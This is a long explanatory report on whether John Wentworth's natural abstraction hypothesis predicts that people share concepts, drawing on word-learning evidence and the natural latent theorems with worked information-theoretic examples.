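# Does the natural abstraction hypothesis predict agreement among humans?

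## What the hypothesis says and what agreement between people could mean

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds, learning about the same world, will come to use roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones humans already use. An abstraction in this sense is a summary of some part of the world that keeps the information useful for predicting other parts and drops the rest. John Wentworth set out the hypothesis as an empirical claim in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). He worked on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

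People disagree about what a word covers and which things are alike, even though they seem like the easy case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since they live in the same world and have brains built on nearly the same plan. John Maxwell raised this as an objection in the comments under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. He wrote that people from different languages, cultures and academic fields come up with different abstractions, as do researchers within one field, although they all have much the same cognitive machinery. He was inclined to conclude that the strong form of the hypothesis is false. Whether he is right depends on exactly what the hypothesis claims and what sort of disagreement his examples show.

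### The three parts of the hypothesis

A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox can ignore nearly all of that motion and track one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, works through a similar case, a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any error in an observer's estimate of their velocities, so after a short time almost nothing about the starting state helps to predict the motion. Only the few quantities that collisions don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, remain useful. They are the best summary for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, however differently their minds work.

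Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it. Convergence is the claim that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately-the-same summaries". Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.

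One claim can be true without the other. The gas example supports abstractability, since it concerns what anyone could predict about a gas, but it leaves open whether a given mind will keep track of energy and volume. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) emphasizes this point and treats convergence as a fact about learners under similar pressures, which may not reveal much about the structure of the world.

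Abstractability could be true even if there were no people, so it doesn't predict agreement among them. Convergence does predict some agreement, because humans are among the minds it covers. Human-compatibility assumes some agreement, since it refers to the abstractions "used by humans" as though there were one set. Wentworth's proposed test makes the same assumption. The test is to build a tool that computes the abstractions in an environment, run it on the real world, and see whether humans recognise the results. If people differed widely in what they recognised, the test would need to specify which people.

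It is harder to say how much agreement the hypothesis predicts, because Wentworth hedges the claim. His lecture slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, apply it to "most human concepts". In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*), he said that humans use the natural abstractions "for the most part", and he allowed that people sometimes miss one. A single badly formed human concept would therefore not refute the hypothesis.

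*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, breaks convergence into narrower claims. One is that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. One mind may track a rotating gear's speed and another its temperature, while neither tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. On this reading, two people can lack each other's concepts even though both are using natural ones.

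The other claim is that the abstractions minds use are roughly discrete. According to this claim, a mind may track a gear's speed *ω*, its temperature *T*, or both, but not a blend *aω + bT*, even though varying *a* and *b* would give an endless family of slightly different summaries. In his replies under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth concludes that one person may have the concept of snow while another lacks it, but two people should not have intuitive notions of snow that differ by only an arbitrarily small amount.

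This is probably the sharpest thing the hypothesis predicts about humans. A commenter immediately objected that concepts should vary a little whenever values, training or senses do. Wentworth answered with a picture of points on a plane that fall into six clumps. Different clustering methods will disagree slightly about which clump a stray point belongs to. Some will find all six clumps and others will merge them into two or three, but no method will produce a smooth series of groupings in between. Wentworth therefore accepts small differences at the edges but denies large, continuous ones. His answer relies on a diagram with obvious clumps, and whether the things people think about clump so neatly is part of what needs testing.

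Maxwell named two versions of the hypothesis. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that each subject has one natural set of concepts. Rival schools of thought within a science are evidence against it. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is only that there are few enough good concepts that another mind that learns a wide range of them will probably learn ours too. Wentworth's view, that there is a discrete set of concepts from which each mind takes what it needs, is somewhere between the two.

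### What two people can agree about

"People agree in their concepts" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another. Fish will be the example.

Two people may have the same concepts. For example, both may have a concept of fish, which someone who grew up in a desert might lack. The hypothesis allows this kind of difference, since it requires only that people draw their concepts from a common set.

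People may also draw the same category boundaries, and the standard problem case is the whale. On AXRP, Filan pointed out to Wentworth that some biblical texts seem to count whales as fish, which most people now think is a mistake. Wentworth did not accept that anyone had missed the natural concept. On his account, a word like "fish" points to a cluster of similar things, and a cluster can be well defined without a sharp edge. One can describe the average fish and the main ways in which fish vary, and still have no rule that settles every case. A whale lies at the edge of the fish cluster and also within the range of the mammal cluster. Comparing whales with fish is more useful for studying the shape of their bodies, but whales belong with the mammals for most of what biologists want to know, which concerns metabolism and genes.

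That account of whales is reasonable. It also means that disputes about borderline animals are weak evidence against the hypothesis. A critic would have a stronger case if people disagreed about clear examples, such as whether a trout is a fish.

Judging how similar things are is also different from categorizing them. Two people may both classify dolphins as mammals, but one may still say a dolphin is more like a shark than a cow because she is thinking of how it swims. The psychologist James Hampton argues that similarity underlies many everyday concepts but that others, including logical and mathematical concepts and natural kinds, may have a different basis. If so, people could sort things in much the same way but disagree about how similar they are, or the reverse.

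People can also agree in how they use words, though words and concepts don't match one to one. A cook who asks a supplier for fish may be happy to receive prawns, but she would not point at a prawn in an aquarium and tell her daughter it was a fish. She uses one word for at least two concepts. "Starfish" and "jellyfish" contain the word "fish", though few people think either animal is closely related to trout. Conversely, English and French speakers have different words for nearly the same concept.

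Wentworth distinguishes words from concepts. He thinks looking at what people have words for is a useful heuristic for finding natural abstractions, but people can use the same word for different abstractions in different contexts, and the hypothesis is about the abstractions. Definitions are also a poor guide, because people who define "fish" differently may still sort every creature on a market stall the same way. He told AXRP that he would worry about a word that keeps confusing everyone who uses it because no two speakers have quite the same concept in mind. He takes such confusion as a sign that the word doesn't match a natural abstraction.

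This weakens the part of Maxwell's objection that rests on differences between languages. It weakens the part about academic fields less, because researchers who defend rival models of the same data seldom differ only in vocabulary. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers can record people's words fairly easily but have to infer their concepts.

Finally, people may share beliefs or values. Two people with the same concept of fish can disagree about whether fish feel pain and whether it is wrong to eat them. Disagreement of this sort often presupposes a shared concept. Suppose one citizen values liberty for its own sake and would give up almost none of it for security, while another values it because free people tend to live better, and would trade away a good deal of it. They would probably have trouble arguing about this if they didn't mean roughly the same thing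 by "liberty", so their dispute over how much it matters is some evidence that they share a concept of it.

Fluent argument about liberty is only some evidence that people share the concept, because they can argue for years before noticing that one of them means the absence of interference and the other means the practical ability to do things. Even if people do share a concept of liberty, it may not come from the structure of the world. A commenter under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* found it plausible that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but much less plausible that the concept of justice depends mostly on something outside us, because innate social instincts probably shape it too. Liberty seems closer to justice in this respect. Wentworth applies the hypothesis to the things people care about, which he calls the inputs to human values, and is less sure that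 the values themselves are natural abstractions, so moral disagreement alone is weak evidence against his view.

### Being able to express another person's concept

A weaker relation than any of these is that one person's groupings can be worked out from another's, even though the two differ. For example, an angler at a lake with trout, perch, pike, frogs and ducks might tell the three kinds of fish apart, while her neighbour has only "fish", "frog" and "duck". The angler can always work out what the neighbour would call an animal, since trout, perch and pike are all fish, but the neighbour can't work out which of the three names the angler would give a fish.

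In the vocabulary of this literature each person's category is a latent, a variable inside a mind's model that the mind does not observe directly but that explains what it observes. The neighbour's latent is translatable for the angler because it is a function of hers: she has all the information she needs to express it. *Natural Latents* begins from the question of when such translation is possible, and gives people from different cultures as one of its cases. (The answer there runs through natural latents, which are latents that meet two conditions on how they relate to the observations.)

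Information theory can measure how far a translation falls short. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A, measured in bits. For the suit of a card from a shuffled pack, it is two bits, the same as for two fair coin tosses. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once one knows B. H(suit | colour) is therefore one bit, because a red card may be a heart or a diamond, while H(colour | suit) is zero.

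Translation is perfect when the conditional entropy is zero and nearly perfect when it is small. At the lake, H(neighbour's category | angler's category) is zero, but H(angler's category | neighbour's category) is positive. If both were zero, the two people would have the same categories under different labels.

Translatability can be trivial. A person who remembered every detail of every animal could express anybody's categories, because she had discarded no information. Translatability is therefore informative about shared concepts only when the translator works from a compact summary. It also concerns what she could express with the information she has, which may be more than she ever puts into words.

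### Three sources of difference

When people's concepts differ, a defender of the hypothesis can explain the difference in three ways, none of which implies that there are fewer natural abstractions.

An observation difference arises when two people receive different information because their senses, surroundings or experience differ. Wentworth gives the example of a tribe on an island near the equator who never encounter snow and so never use the concept. Jenner and colleagues add that someone who had never seen snow would learn the concept from very few examples once it snowed. This claim is reasonable, though it rests more on common sense than on evidence.

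In a relevance difference, two people could draw the same distinctions but track different ones because they have different purposes. For example, two friends take the same bus every morning, and the one who uses a wheelchair knows which stops have a raised kerb. The other has seen all the same kerbs and could sort them correctly if asked, but she has never had a reason to. Wentworth's example is an alien who observes the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface, and so probably has no concept of trees. He writes that "Indifference has a similar effect to lack of data." In Wentworth's view, values influence which of the available abstractions a mind picks up, but not which ones are available.

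The angler and her neighbour show a resolution difference, in which one person divides a domain more finely than the other. The usual example is the claim that the Inuit have some fifty words for snow, which *50 words for snow, or conceptual confusion* (2017) describes as generally debunked. The essay's narrower point is that people who deal with something often make distinctions that others do not, such as between packed and loose snow in the far north or between kinds of rain in milder places. Wentworth accepts differences of this kind too, and maintains that the finer concepts are as unambiguous as the coarse ones.

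These explanations overlap. A keen skier distinguishes more kinds of snow than a commuter in a mild city, probably both because she has seen more of it and because she cares more about its condition. Separating the two effects would require changing one thing at a time. For instance, the commuter could live through a snowy winter with no reason to pay attention to the snow, and then take up skiing.

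## The case that people should agree if minds converge at all

People have far more in common with each other than with a computer, even if a skier and a commuter may divide up snow differently. Anyone who expects humans and machines to arrive at the same concepts should therefore expect people to arrive at the same concepts as each other. This is the best case for saying that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement among people, and Maxwell relied on the same reasoning when he offered human disagreement as an objection.

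### Humans as the easiest case

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A wide variety of minds that learn about the same world come to use approximately the same abstractions.
2. Those minds include some as different from each other as a human brain and an artificial neural network.
3. Two human brains are much more alike than a human brain and a neural network.
4. Other things being equal, making two minds more alike does not make them less likely to share abstractions.
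5. Two people should therefore share abstractions at least as closely as a person and a neural network do.

The first premise is the convergence claim, and Wentworth has not settled which minds it covers. When Filan asked him on AXRP what counted as a lot of agents, he answered that his mathematics did not cover this yet. In a reply under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he wrote that he was unsure of the exact class but that it had something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include the training of neural networks. This vagueness is less of a problem for predictions about people than for predictions about machines, because human brains evolved and have limited computing power, so they belong to the class on any reading.

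The claim covers "a wide variety" of minds in the class, not all of them, so humans could be an exception. The third and fourth premises are needed because they make it hard to treat humans as one. It would be very odd if people's concepts matched those of computers but not those of other people.

The third premise is safer as a claim about how brains are built than as a claim about what they have learned. A language model trained on English text has learned a lot about cricket, while a farmer in the Andes may never have heard of it, so an English cricket fan could easily share more cricket concepts with the model than with the farmer. The argument is strongest, then, for people who have had similar experiences.

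Its conclusion is also only comparative. One could test it by giving people and neural networks the same sorting task, but the comparison could mislead if the networks had learned from human judgements. Suppose each person's rating of how typical a sparrow is of birds equals the group average plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent with variance σ². The expected squared difference is then 2σ² between two people's ratings and σ² between one person's rating and the average. A machine that had learned the average would therefore seem closer to each person than people are to one another, even though it had learned the concept from them.

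### Learning the word "apple"

Wentworth's most detailed evidence that people share concepts comes from how quickly children learn words. On AXRP, he describes a baby who sees an apple, hears someone say "apple", and more or less understands the word after one or two examples. He contrasts this with brute-force learning, which starts with every possible rule for sorting images into apples and everything else, and eliminates the rules that give a wrong answer.

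A very small image shows why brute force fails. If an image has four pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images. A rule labels each of them yes or no, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each new labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules. After fifteen images, two rules remain, and they give the sixteenth image different labels. The learner has to see every possible image, because the labels on some images give no information about the others.

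In general, an image of *n* bits allows 2ⁿ different images and 2^(2ⁿ) rules, and a brute-force learner needs 2ⁿ labelled examples to single out one rule. Wentworth's figures are for *n* = 1,000,000. The number of examples needed is then 2^1,000,000, which has about 301,000 digits, whereas the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. (In the interview he calls this a one-megabyte image, which would be eight million bits. The figures fit one megabit, the size he uses with David Lorell, his co-author on *Natural Latents*, when they repeat the argument in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*.)

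Since the baby manages with one or two examples, it can't have started with all those rules. It must already have had a fairly short list of things a word might mean before it heard the word. *Natural Latents* also concludes that before hearing a word, a child must have done nearly all the work of identifying what it could refer to.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so two labels could distinguish only four candidates, far too few for a child who will learn thousands of words. Wentworth and Lorell address this with a model in which the learner first sorts what it sees into clusters without using words, then attaches words to them. If a child has a thousand clusters that don't overlap, one clear example of an apple picks out one of the thousand, which is about ten bits of information, so the child needs only about one example for each word.

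Everyday categories overlap. A parent who points at the family pet and says "dog" is also pointing at a mammal, an animal and a particular individual, Rex. Something has to lead the child to guess that the word means dogs, as the parent intended, rather than all animals.

A short list of possible concepts helps a child only if it includes the parent's concept or something close to it. Otherwise the child would settle quickly on a wrong one. Parent and child must therefore have narrowed down the possibilities in much the same way before they could discuss them. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions explain how, because there are only a limited number of good summaries of the world and both people have found them. Learning biases that all humans are born with would also explain it.

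The claim that babies need only one or two examples probably overstates how easily they learn words in everyday life. Nina Schoener, Peter Schoener and colleagues point out in *Partial Word Learning from Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* that most uses of a word, even around young children, don't make its meaning very clear. Researchers disagree about whether children learn mostly from the rare clear cases or by gradually combining information from many unclear ones.

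But this hardly matters, because people see far fewer examples than brute force would require. A child who received a clear example of an apple every second, for twelve hours a day until the age of eighteen, would have seen about 2²⁸ of them. Brute force would require 2^1,000,000. So on any realistic estimate of how many examples people get, they must start with a restricted set of candidates.

### Counting agreement as evidence

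Proponents of the hypothesis treat human agreement as evidence for it. *Natural Latents* lists three kinds of evidence that minds converge. The first is that "language works at all" between humans. The others are that neural networks seem to contain concepts people can recognise, and that different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. The paper concludes that minds converge by default, at least to a large extent.

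On AXRP, Wentworth also used human agreement to argue about what causes convergence. He observed that an agent could encrypt everything it perceived, decrypt it just before acting, and still behave optimally, although the processing in between would look like noise. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee recognisable concepts, let alone shared ones. Since humans seem to converge on similar abstractions, he inferred that something besides performance must favour them. He suggested that selection favours strategies that keep working when the data or the internal machinery changes a little.

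Anyone who counts shared concepts as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis has to count a lack of shared concepts as evidence against it. For example, a defender who cites a toddler's grasp of "apple" as support can't dismiss disagreement between adults as irrelevant.

Most people who doubt the hypothesis would still expect creatures with such similar brains to have similar concepts, so agreement among humans supports it only modestly. Widespread disagreement would be stronger evidence against it, because convergence would have failed where it should have been easiest, so Maxwell's objection deserves to be taken seriously. But disagreement counts against the hypothesis only if it is of a kind that the hypothesis rules out, and the evidence from language shows much less about some kinds of agreement than others.

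### How much agreement a language needs

Suppose two flatmates have slightly different concepts of a mug. One thinks a mug must have a handle, and the other uses the word for anything sturdy that holds hot tea. "Pass me the mug" works as long as there is exactly one thing on the table that both would call a mug. They might not notice the difference for years, until one of them buys a cup without a handle. So successful conversation is good evidence that people agree about clear examples, but poor evidence that they draw the same boundaries.

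Children's mistakes also fit the idea that they choose from a limited set of plausible meanings. Ferreira (2019) gathered 236 reported cases of overextension, in which a child uses a word too broadly, as when a toddler calls a horse "dog". A computational model reproduced these word-object pairings with 84% accuracy, so the mistakes seem to follow a pattern. But they also mean that a few examples are often not enough for a child to learn where adults stop using a word. Children's usage becomes more conventional as they grow up, and some of the eventual agreement may come from years of hearing other people talk rather than from concepts they had before they knew the word.

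In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth uses word learning to support the stronger claim that abstractions are discrete. He says this discreteness is why people can learn a word without a vast number of examples. Quick learning does require a restricted set of candidate meanings, but they need not be discrete.

People can learn a concept easily even if it isn't discrete or natural. Suppose a learner knows only that a speaker starts calling men "tall" somewhere between 160 and 200 centimetres. Each time she asks about a man in the middle of the remaining range, the answer halves it. After four questions she has narrowed the cut-off to a range of 2.5 centimetres, which is close enough for almost any conversation. Yet the possible cut-offs form a continuum, and hers may never match the speaker's exactly. Wentworth could reply that "tall" is not a natural abstraction, but people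 still learn the word easily, so ease of learning isn't enough to show that a concept is natural.

The argument provides even less support for agreement about which things are similar. Two people can learn the word "dolphin" easily and still disagree about whether a dolphin is more like a shark or a cow. People can also learn the same word without sharing beliefs or values.

Word learning supports a limited form of translatability. A child who has learned "apple" has found something in her own model of the world that functions roughly like her parent's concept. She can use it to work out which object her parent wants, even if the two concepts differ on borderline cases.

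All of this applies best to words for things that one person can point out to another. Nobody learns "inflation" or "justice" from a single example, so the speed at which babies learn "apple" gives little reason to expect the same agreement on those words. Vocabulary is also a biased sample of human concepts, because a concept that one person has and nobody else can pick up is unlikely to become a common word. Thousands of learnable words show that people share many concepts, but not that they share most of their concepts.

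Even where the argument works, it doesn't specify how much agreement to expect. The original statement of the hypothesis, in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, says "approximately the same" without giving a figure. A small experiment in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* shows that the degree of agreement can matter a lot. Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice on a well-known dataset of about 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements. The runs differed only in their starting points, so they were more alike as learners than any two people are.

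Each run's cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1.58 bits for three labels. Learning a flower's label in one run left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. Knowing one label therefore removed about 86% of the uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell considered the remaining error reasonable. They also called the model a toy, too simple to capture the meaning of even one everyday word, so the figure can't serve as a standard for people. But if two runs of one program can differ by this much and still count as converging, a critic can't refute the hypothesis just by showing that two people's categories differ a little. Defenders have not said how large a difference would refute it.

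## What the natural latent theorems guarantee for two people

Two runs of a clustering program can put a few irises in different clusters because they started from different points. A theory of agreement should pick out the concepts that don't depend on such accidents. Wentworth and Lorell attempt this in *Natural Latents* by proving that, under certain assumptions, one person must have the information needed to express another's concept. On this approach, the hypothesis predicts agreement among people only where those assumptions hold, and the proofs can't show how often they do.

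The paper starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions even if their internal parts are completely different. So two people who always expect the same things to happen might think about them in quite different terms. The theorems identify concepts that anyone with a good enough model can reconstruct, whatever terms they think in.

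### The assumptions

Alice and Bob each model the same part of the world. Both models include at least two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph or the weather on two days. Each model also contains a latent, *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob, that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

The paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on observables, meaning they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about anything else in the world, but they have to divide up what they observe in the same way, so that Alice's X₁ is also Bob's X₁.

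It also assumes mediation. Once Alice knows her latent, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A)

The same holds for Bob and *B*. The paper's example is a die with an unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they give clues about the bias. Someone who knew the bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones, so the bias mediates between them.

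A further condition, redundancy, requires that X₁ alone determines the latent and that X₂ alone does too. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour. It may not mediate between the patches, since they could also have the lighting in common. The bias of a die mediates between single rolls but is not redundant, because one roll gives very little information about it.

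A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any fair-sized chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no further information about their motion in a distant one.

### Why Bob can express Alice's concept

The central theorem is that if *M* mediates between X₁ and X₂, and *R* is redundant across them, then *R* is a function of *M*. The latents *M* and *R* can belong to different people.

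To see why, suppose Bob knows *M* but thinks *R* could still be either red or blue. X₁ alone determines *R*, so looking at X₁ would tell him the colour. X₂ also determines *R*, so he would also learn something about X₂. But *M* is a mediator, so X₁ can't tell him anything about X₂ that he didn't already know from *M*. So he must have known the colour as soon as he knew *M*.

Bob's latent mediates by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines hers and H(A|B) = 0. Bob can therefore express Alice's concept, even if he also tracks much that she ignores. If his latent is natural too, each determines the other.

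The paper also proves the converse, that Alice can be sure Bob can express her latent only if it is natural. Bob might memorise all of X₁ and use that as his latent. This counts as a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing by looking at it again. Bob can then express Alice's latent only if it is a function of X₁. He might equally have memorised X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

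The converse depends on Alice's own latent being a mediator. Otherwise, a "concept" that has the same value for everything would meet the guarantee, because anybody can express it.

The converse shows only that a concept that fails the conditions lacks a guarantee covering every possible Bob, including one who memorises every pixel. Actual people vary far less than that, and two of them may understand each other's concepts perfectly even when the concepts aren't natural, perhaps because they had the same teacher.

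### Approximate concepts and the coin example

Few everyday concepts would meet these conditions exactly. Jenner and colleagues objected that Wentworth's earlier theorems described infinite limits, whereas people form abstractions about finite things at finite distances. *Natural Latents* partly answers this objection by bounding how much a translation can lose when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately.

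Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once one knows *M*. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about *R* that can remain after seeing just one of the observables. Then

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

With two observables, the bound follows from splitting the uncertainty about *R* into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(R|M) = I(R; X₁|M) + H(R|X₁, M)

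The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines *R*. The middle term is the information that *R* and X₁ share given *M*. It is at most ε_med + ε_red, because X₂ also determines *R* to within ε_red, and X₂ and X₁ share at most ε_med given *M*.

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will almost certainly have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about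 0.12 bits.

This estimate is cautious because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero. The paper leaves it as an exercise to show that this lowers the bound to 0.058. Calculated directly, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, out of one bit for the median.

The translation works only from the bias to the median, which here is the side that comes up more often in a batch. Someone who knows the bias can nearly always predict the median, but the median alone isn't enough to recover the bias. The median is redundant but not natural, because it doesn't explain why two batches of 1,000 flips from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time both contain about 900 heads.

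### Flour and salt

An example invented for this report shows how the theorems apply to people who pay attention to different things. A baker makes each loaf from wheat, spelt, rye or barley, with equal probability, and salts half of her loaves regardless of the flour. She then cuts a loaf in two. X₁ is everything one could learn from looking at and tasting the left half, and X₂ is the same for the right half. Each half reveals the flour, *s* (two bits), and whether the loaf contains salt, *w* (one bit). The pattern of air holes in each half is unrelated to the pattern in the other.

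The natural latent is the three-bit pair (*s*, *w*). It is redundant because either half is enough to work it out. It also mediates, because once one knows the flour and the salt, the only thing left to learn about either half is its air holes.

Suppose the baker keeps track of both the flour and the salt. A miller cares only about the flour, and a man with high blood pressure only about the salt. A customer cares only whether a loaf is pale (wheat or spelt) or dark (rye or barley).

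| Person | Keeps track of | Information in the concept | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | flour and salt | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Miller | flour | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Man with high blood pressure | salt | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Customer | pale or dark | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The miller's concept and the salt-watcher's concept share no information. Knowing whether a loaf is salted leaves both bits of uncertainty about its flour, and knowing its flour leaves the one bit of uncertainty about its salt. Neither person can express the other's concept at all, even though both concepts are functions of (*s*, *w*) and the baker can express both.

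This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither of them has a mediator. If the miller knows the flour and then tastes salt in the left half, she has learned something about the right half. For someone who tracks only salt, ε_med is two bits and ε_red for the flour is zero, so the error bound allows H(s|w) to be as high as two bits, which is all the uncertainty there was to begin with.

Like the angler and her neighbour, the miller and the customer can translate in only one direction, from the miller's finer categories to the customer's coarser ones. "Pale" leaves the customer with one bit of uncertainty about the flour.

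The theorem treats (*s*, *w*) as a single package with eight possible values and doesn't determine how a person divides it into concepts. A second baker might have a concept of flour but, instead of a concept of salt, an odd concept, "matched", that covers pale loaves with salt and dark loaves without it. Her two concepts together contain the same three bits as the first baker's, so the two women can translate everything perfectly. But "matched" alone carries no information about whether a loaf is salted. The guarantee covers everything the bakers know about what the two halves have in common, but their individual words may still not correspond.

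Other observables can separate the concepts. Suppose X₂ is now how thirsty people get after eating the loaf, which reliably indicates the salt but is unrelated to the flour. The natural latent between half a loaf and the eaters' thirst is then salt alone. Anyone who wanted to explain both patterns would have a good reason to keep salt as a separate concept, and "matched" would be an awkward substitute.

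*Condensation* (2025) introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers many observables at once. The theory sorts latents by which observables they help to explain, so salt would get its own place once an observable depended on salt but not on flour. Eisenstat proves that, in the ideal case, any two such models match latent by latent if each latent is counted together with the broader ones above it. This is closer to what people mean by sharing concepts, since a person who knows about dogs also has some idea of mammals and animals. But it also requires more, because a single example has to be enough to work out every latent that bears on it, which is a hard condition for human experience to meet.

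### Which assumption each difference breaks

The three sources of difference between people affect the theorem in different ways.

Different observations lead two people to assign different probabilities to the same observables. One of Wentworth's islanders and someone who grew up in Norway don't assign the same probability to a white roof next to a white field, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their concepts of snow. But they only need to agree on the pair of observables in question, so they may still meet the conditions for fish or fire.

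A difference in what two people find relevant breaks mediation, at least if a person's latent contains only what she keeps track of. The miller ignores salt, so her latent doesn't explain why both halves taste alike. But the miller, like the bus passenger who never thinks about kerbs, could answer correctly if someone asked, so her model must represent salt somewhere. If her latent includes everything she could use in a prediction, it does mediate and the theorem applies in full. If she thought the saltiness of one half had nothing to do with the other, her predictions would differ from the baker's, and agreement on observables would fail instead.

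The theorem guarantees much more about what people could express than about which concepts they use. Two people who can predict the same things may still use concepts that have nothing in common.

When two people differ in resolution, translation is guaranteed in only one direction. Suppose the customer can't see or taste any difference between wheat and spelt, or between rye and barley, and now keeps track of salt as well as colour. Her latent is natural for what she can perceive. The baker can predict those things just as well, and the baker's latent mediates between them. All the assumptions therefore hold for the customer's coarser observations, so the baker must be able to express the customer's concept. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because the customer can't identify the flour from what she perceives in half a loaf.

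One-way translation depends on each flour falling entirely within one of the customer's groups. If she grouped wheat with spelt while a friend grouped wheat with rye, their groupings would cross, and neither could be translated into the other. Researchers can look for such crossings in data.

### When two people almost agree

Two people never assign exactly the same probabilities to everything, and the guarantee does not generally survive even a small disagreement about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that takes a million random bits as input and outputs a million bits. Suppose Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly one in a quadrillion.

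For Alice, the natural latent is the whole message, because that is what the input and output have in common. For Bob it is empty, because he expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Alice and Bob are only about 50 bits of evidence apart. If Bob saw the first 50 bits of output match the input, he would think the channel as likely as not to make copies.

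This rules out any general theorem that people whose predictions are close, by the usual information-theoretic measure, must have natural latents that are close too. Some commenters under the post doubted that the counterexample matters much. One pointed out that Alice and Bob in effect live in very different worlds, and that people whose experience of the real world differs only slightly probably don't differ in this way. That seems right for bread. Another commenter observed that one decisive experiment can completely change how researchers model a system, even though its report contains little information compared with the system. If so, the counterexample may describe rival schools of thought quite well, since they could have very different concepts even when only one good experiment separates them.

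The post suggests several repairs. One is to assume that there is a single true distribution and that both people look for latents that are natural over it. This fits the idea that everyone lives in the same world, but nobody can observe the whole distribution, so agreement then depends on how well each person has learned it. Another is to build latents with a method based on resampling each observable from the others. A later addition to the post proves a limit on how badly two people's latents can match if both use this method. The limit gets looser as the number of observables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

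This makes Maxwell's academic fields a hard case for the theorem. Rival theorists often disagree about what will happen, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The theorem is more useful when a new theory keeps the successful predictions of an old one. *Natural Latents* gives the example of general relativity, which has to reduce to Newton's theory in the right conditions. The theorem guarantees that Newtonian concepts carry over if they were natural latents over things both theories predict and the new theory also explains how those things are related.

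### Where no natural latent exists

If a subject has no natural latent, the theorems guarantee nothing, even for two people who make identical predictions. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ is possible, however unlikely, only constant functions always match, so any correlation between X₁ and X₂ rules out an exact natural latent. In ordinary life, many combinations are unlikely but possible, and according to the paper, the interesting cases are usually approximate.

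Sometimes even a good approximation is hard to find. Suppose that two weather stations in neighbouring valleys each record rain on half of all days, and that they agree on nine days out of ten. Their records share 0.53 bits of information. Alice takes the first station's record as her idea of the local weather, and Bob takes the second's. They can make the same predictions, and each latent mediates perfectly, though only in the trivial way that a copy of one observable always does. But H(A|B) and H(B|A) are both 0.47 bits, almost half of what each latent contains. An empty latent would be fully redundant but would leave all 0.53 bits unexplained. Alice and Bob can therefore have different concepts here without either having missed anything.

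A die's bias is hard to estimate from one roll but much easier from 500, so the paper recommends treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 each. Similarly, a year of records from either station might show clearly that the region has a rainy season, although a single day's record can't. This suggests that people should agree more about patterns across many cases than about conditions on a particular day.

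It is an open question how often natural latents exist for the things people talk about. Temperature is a clear example from physics, but it isn't obvious what the observables would be for a concept like justice.

### From information to concepts

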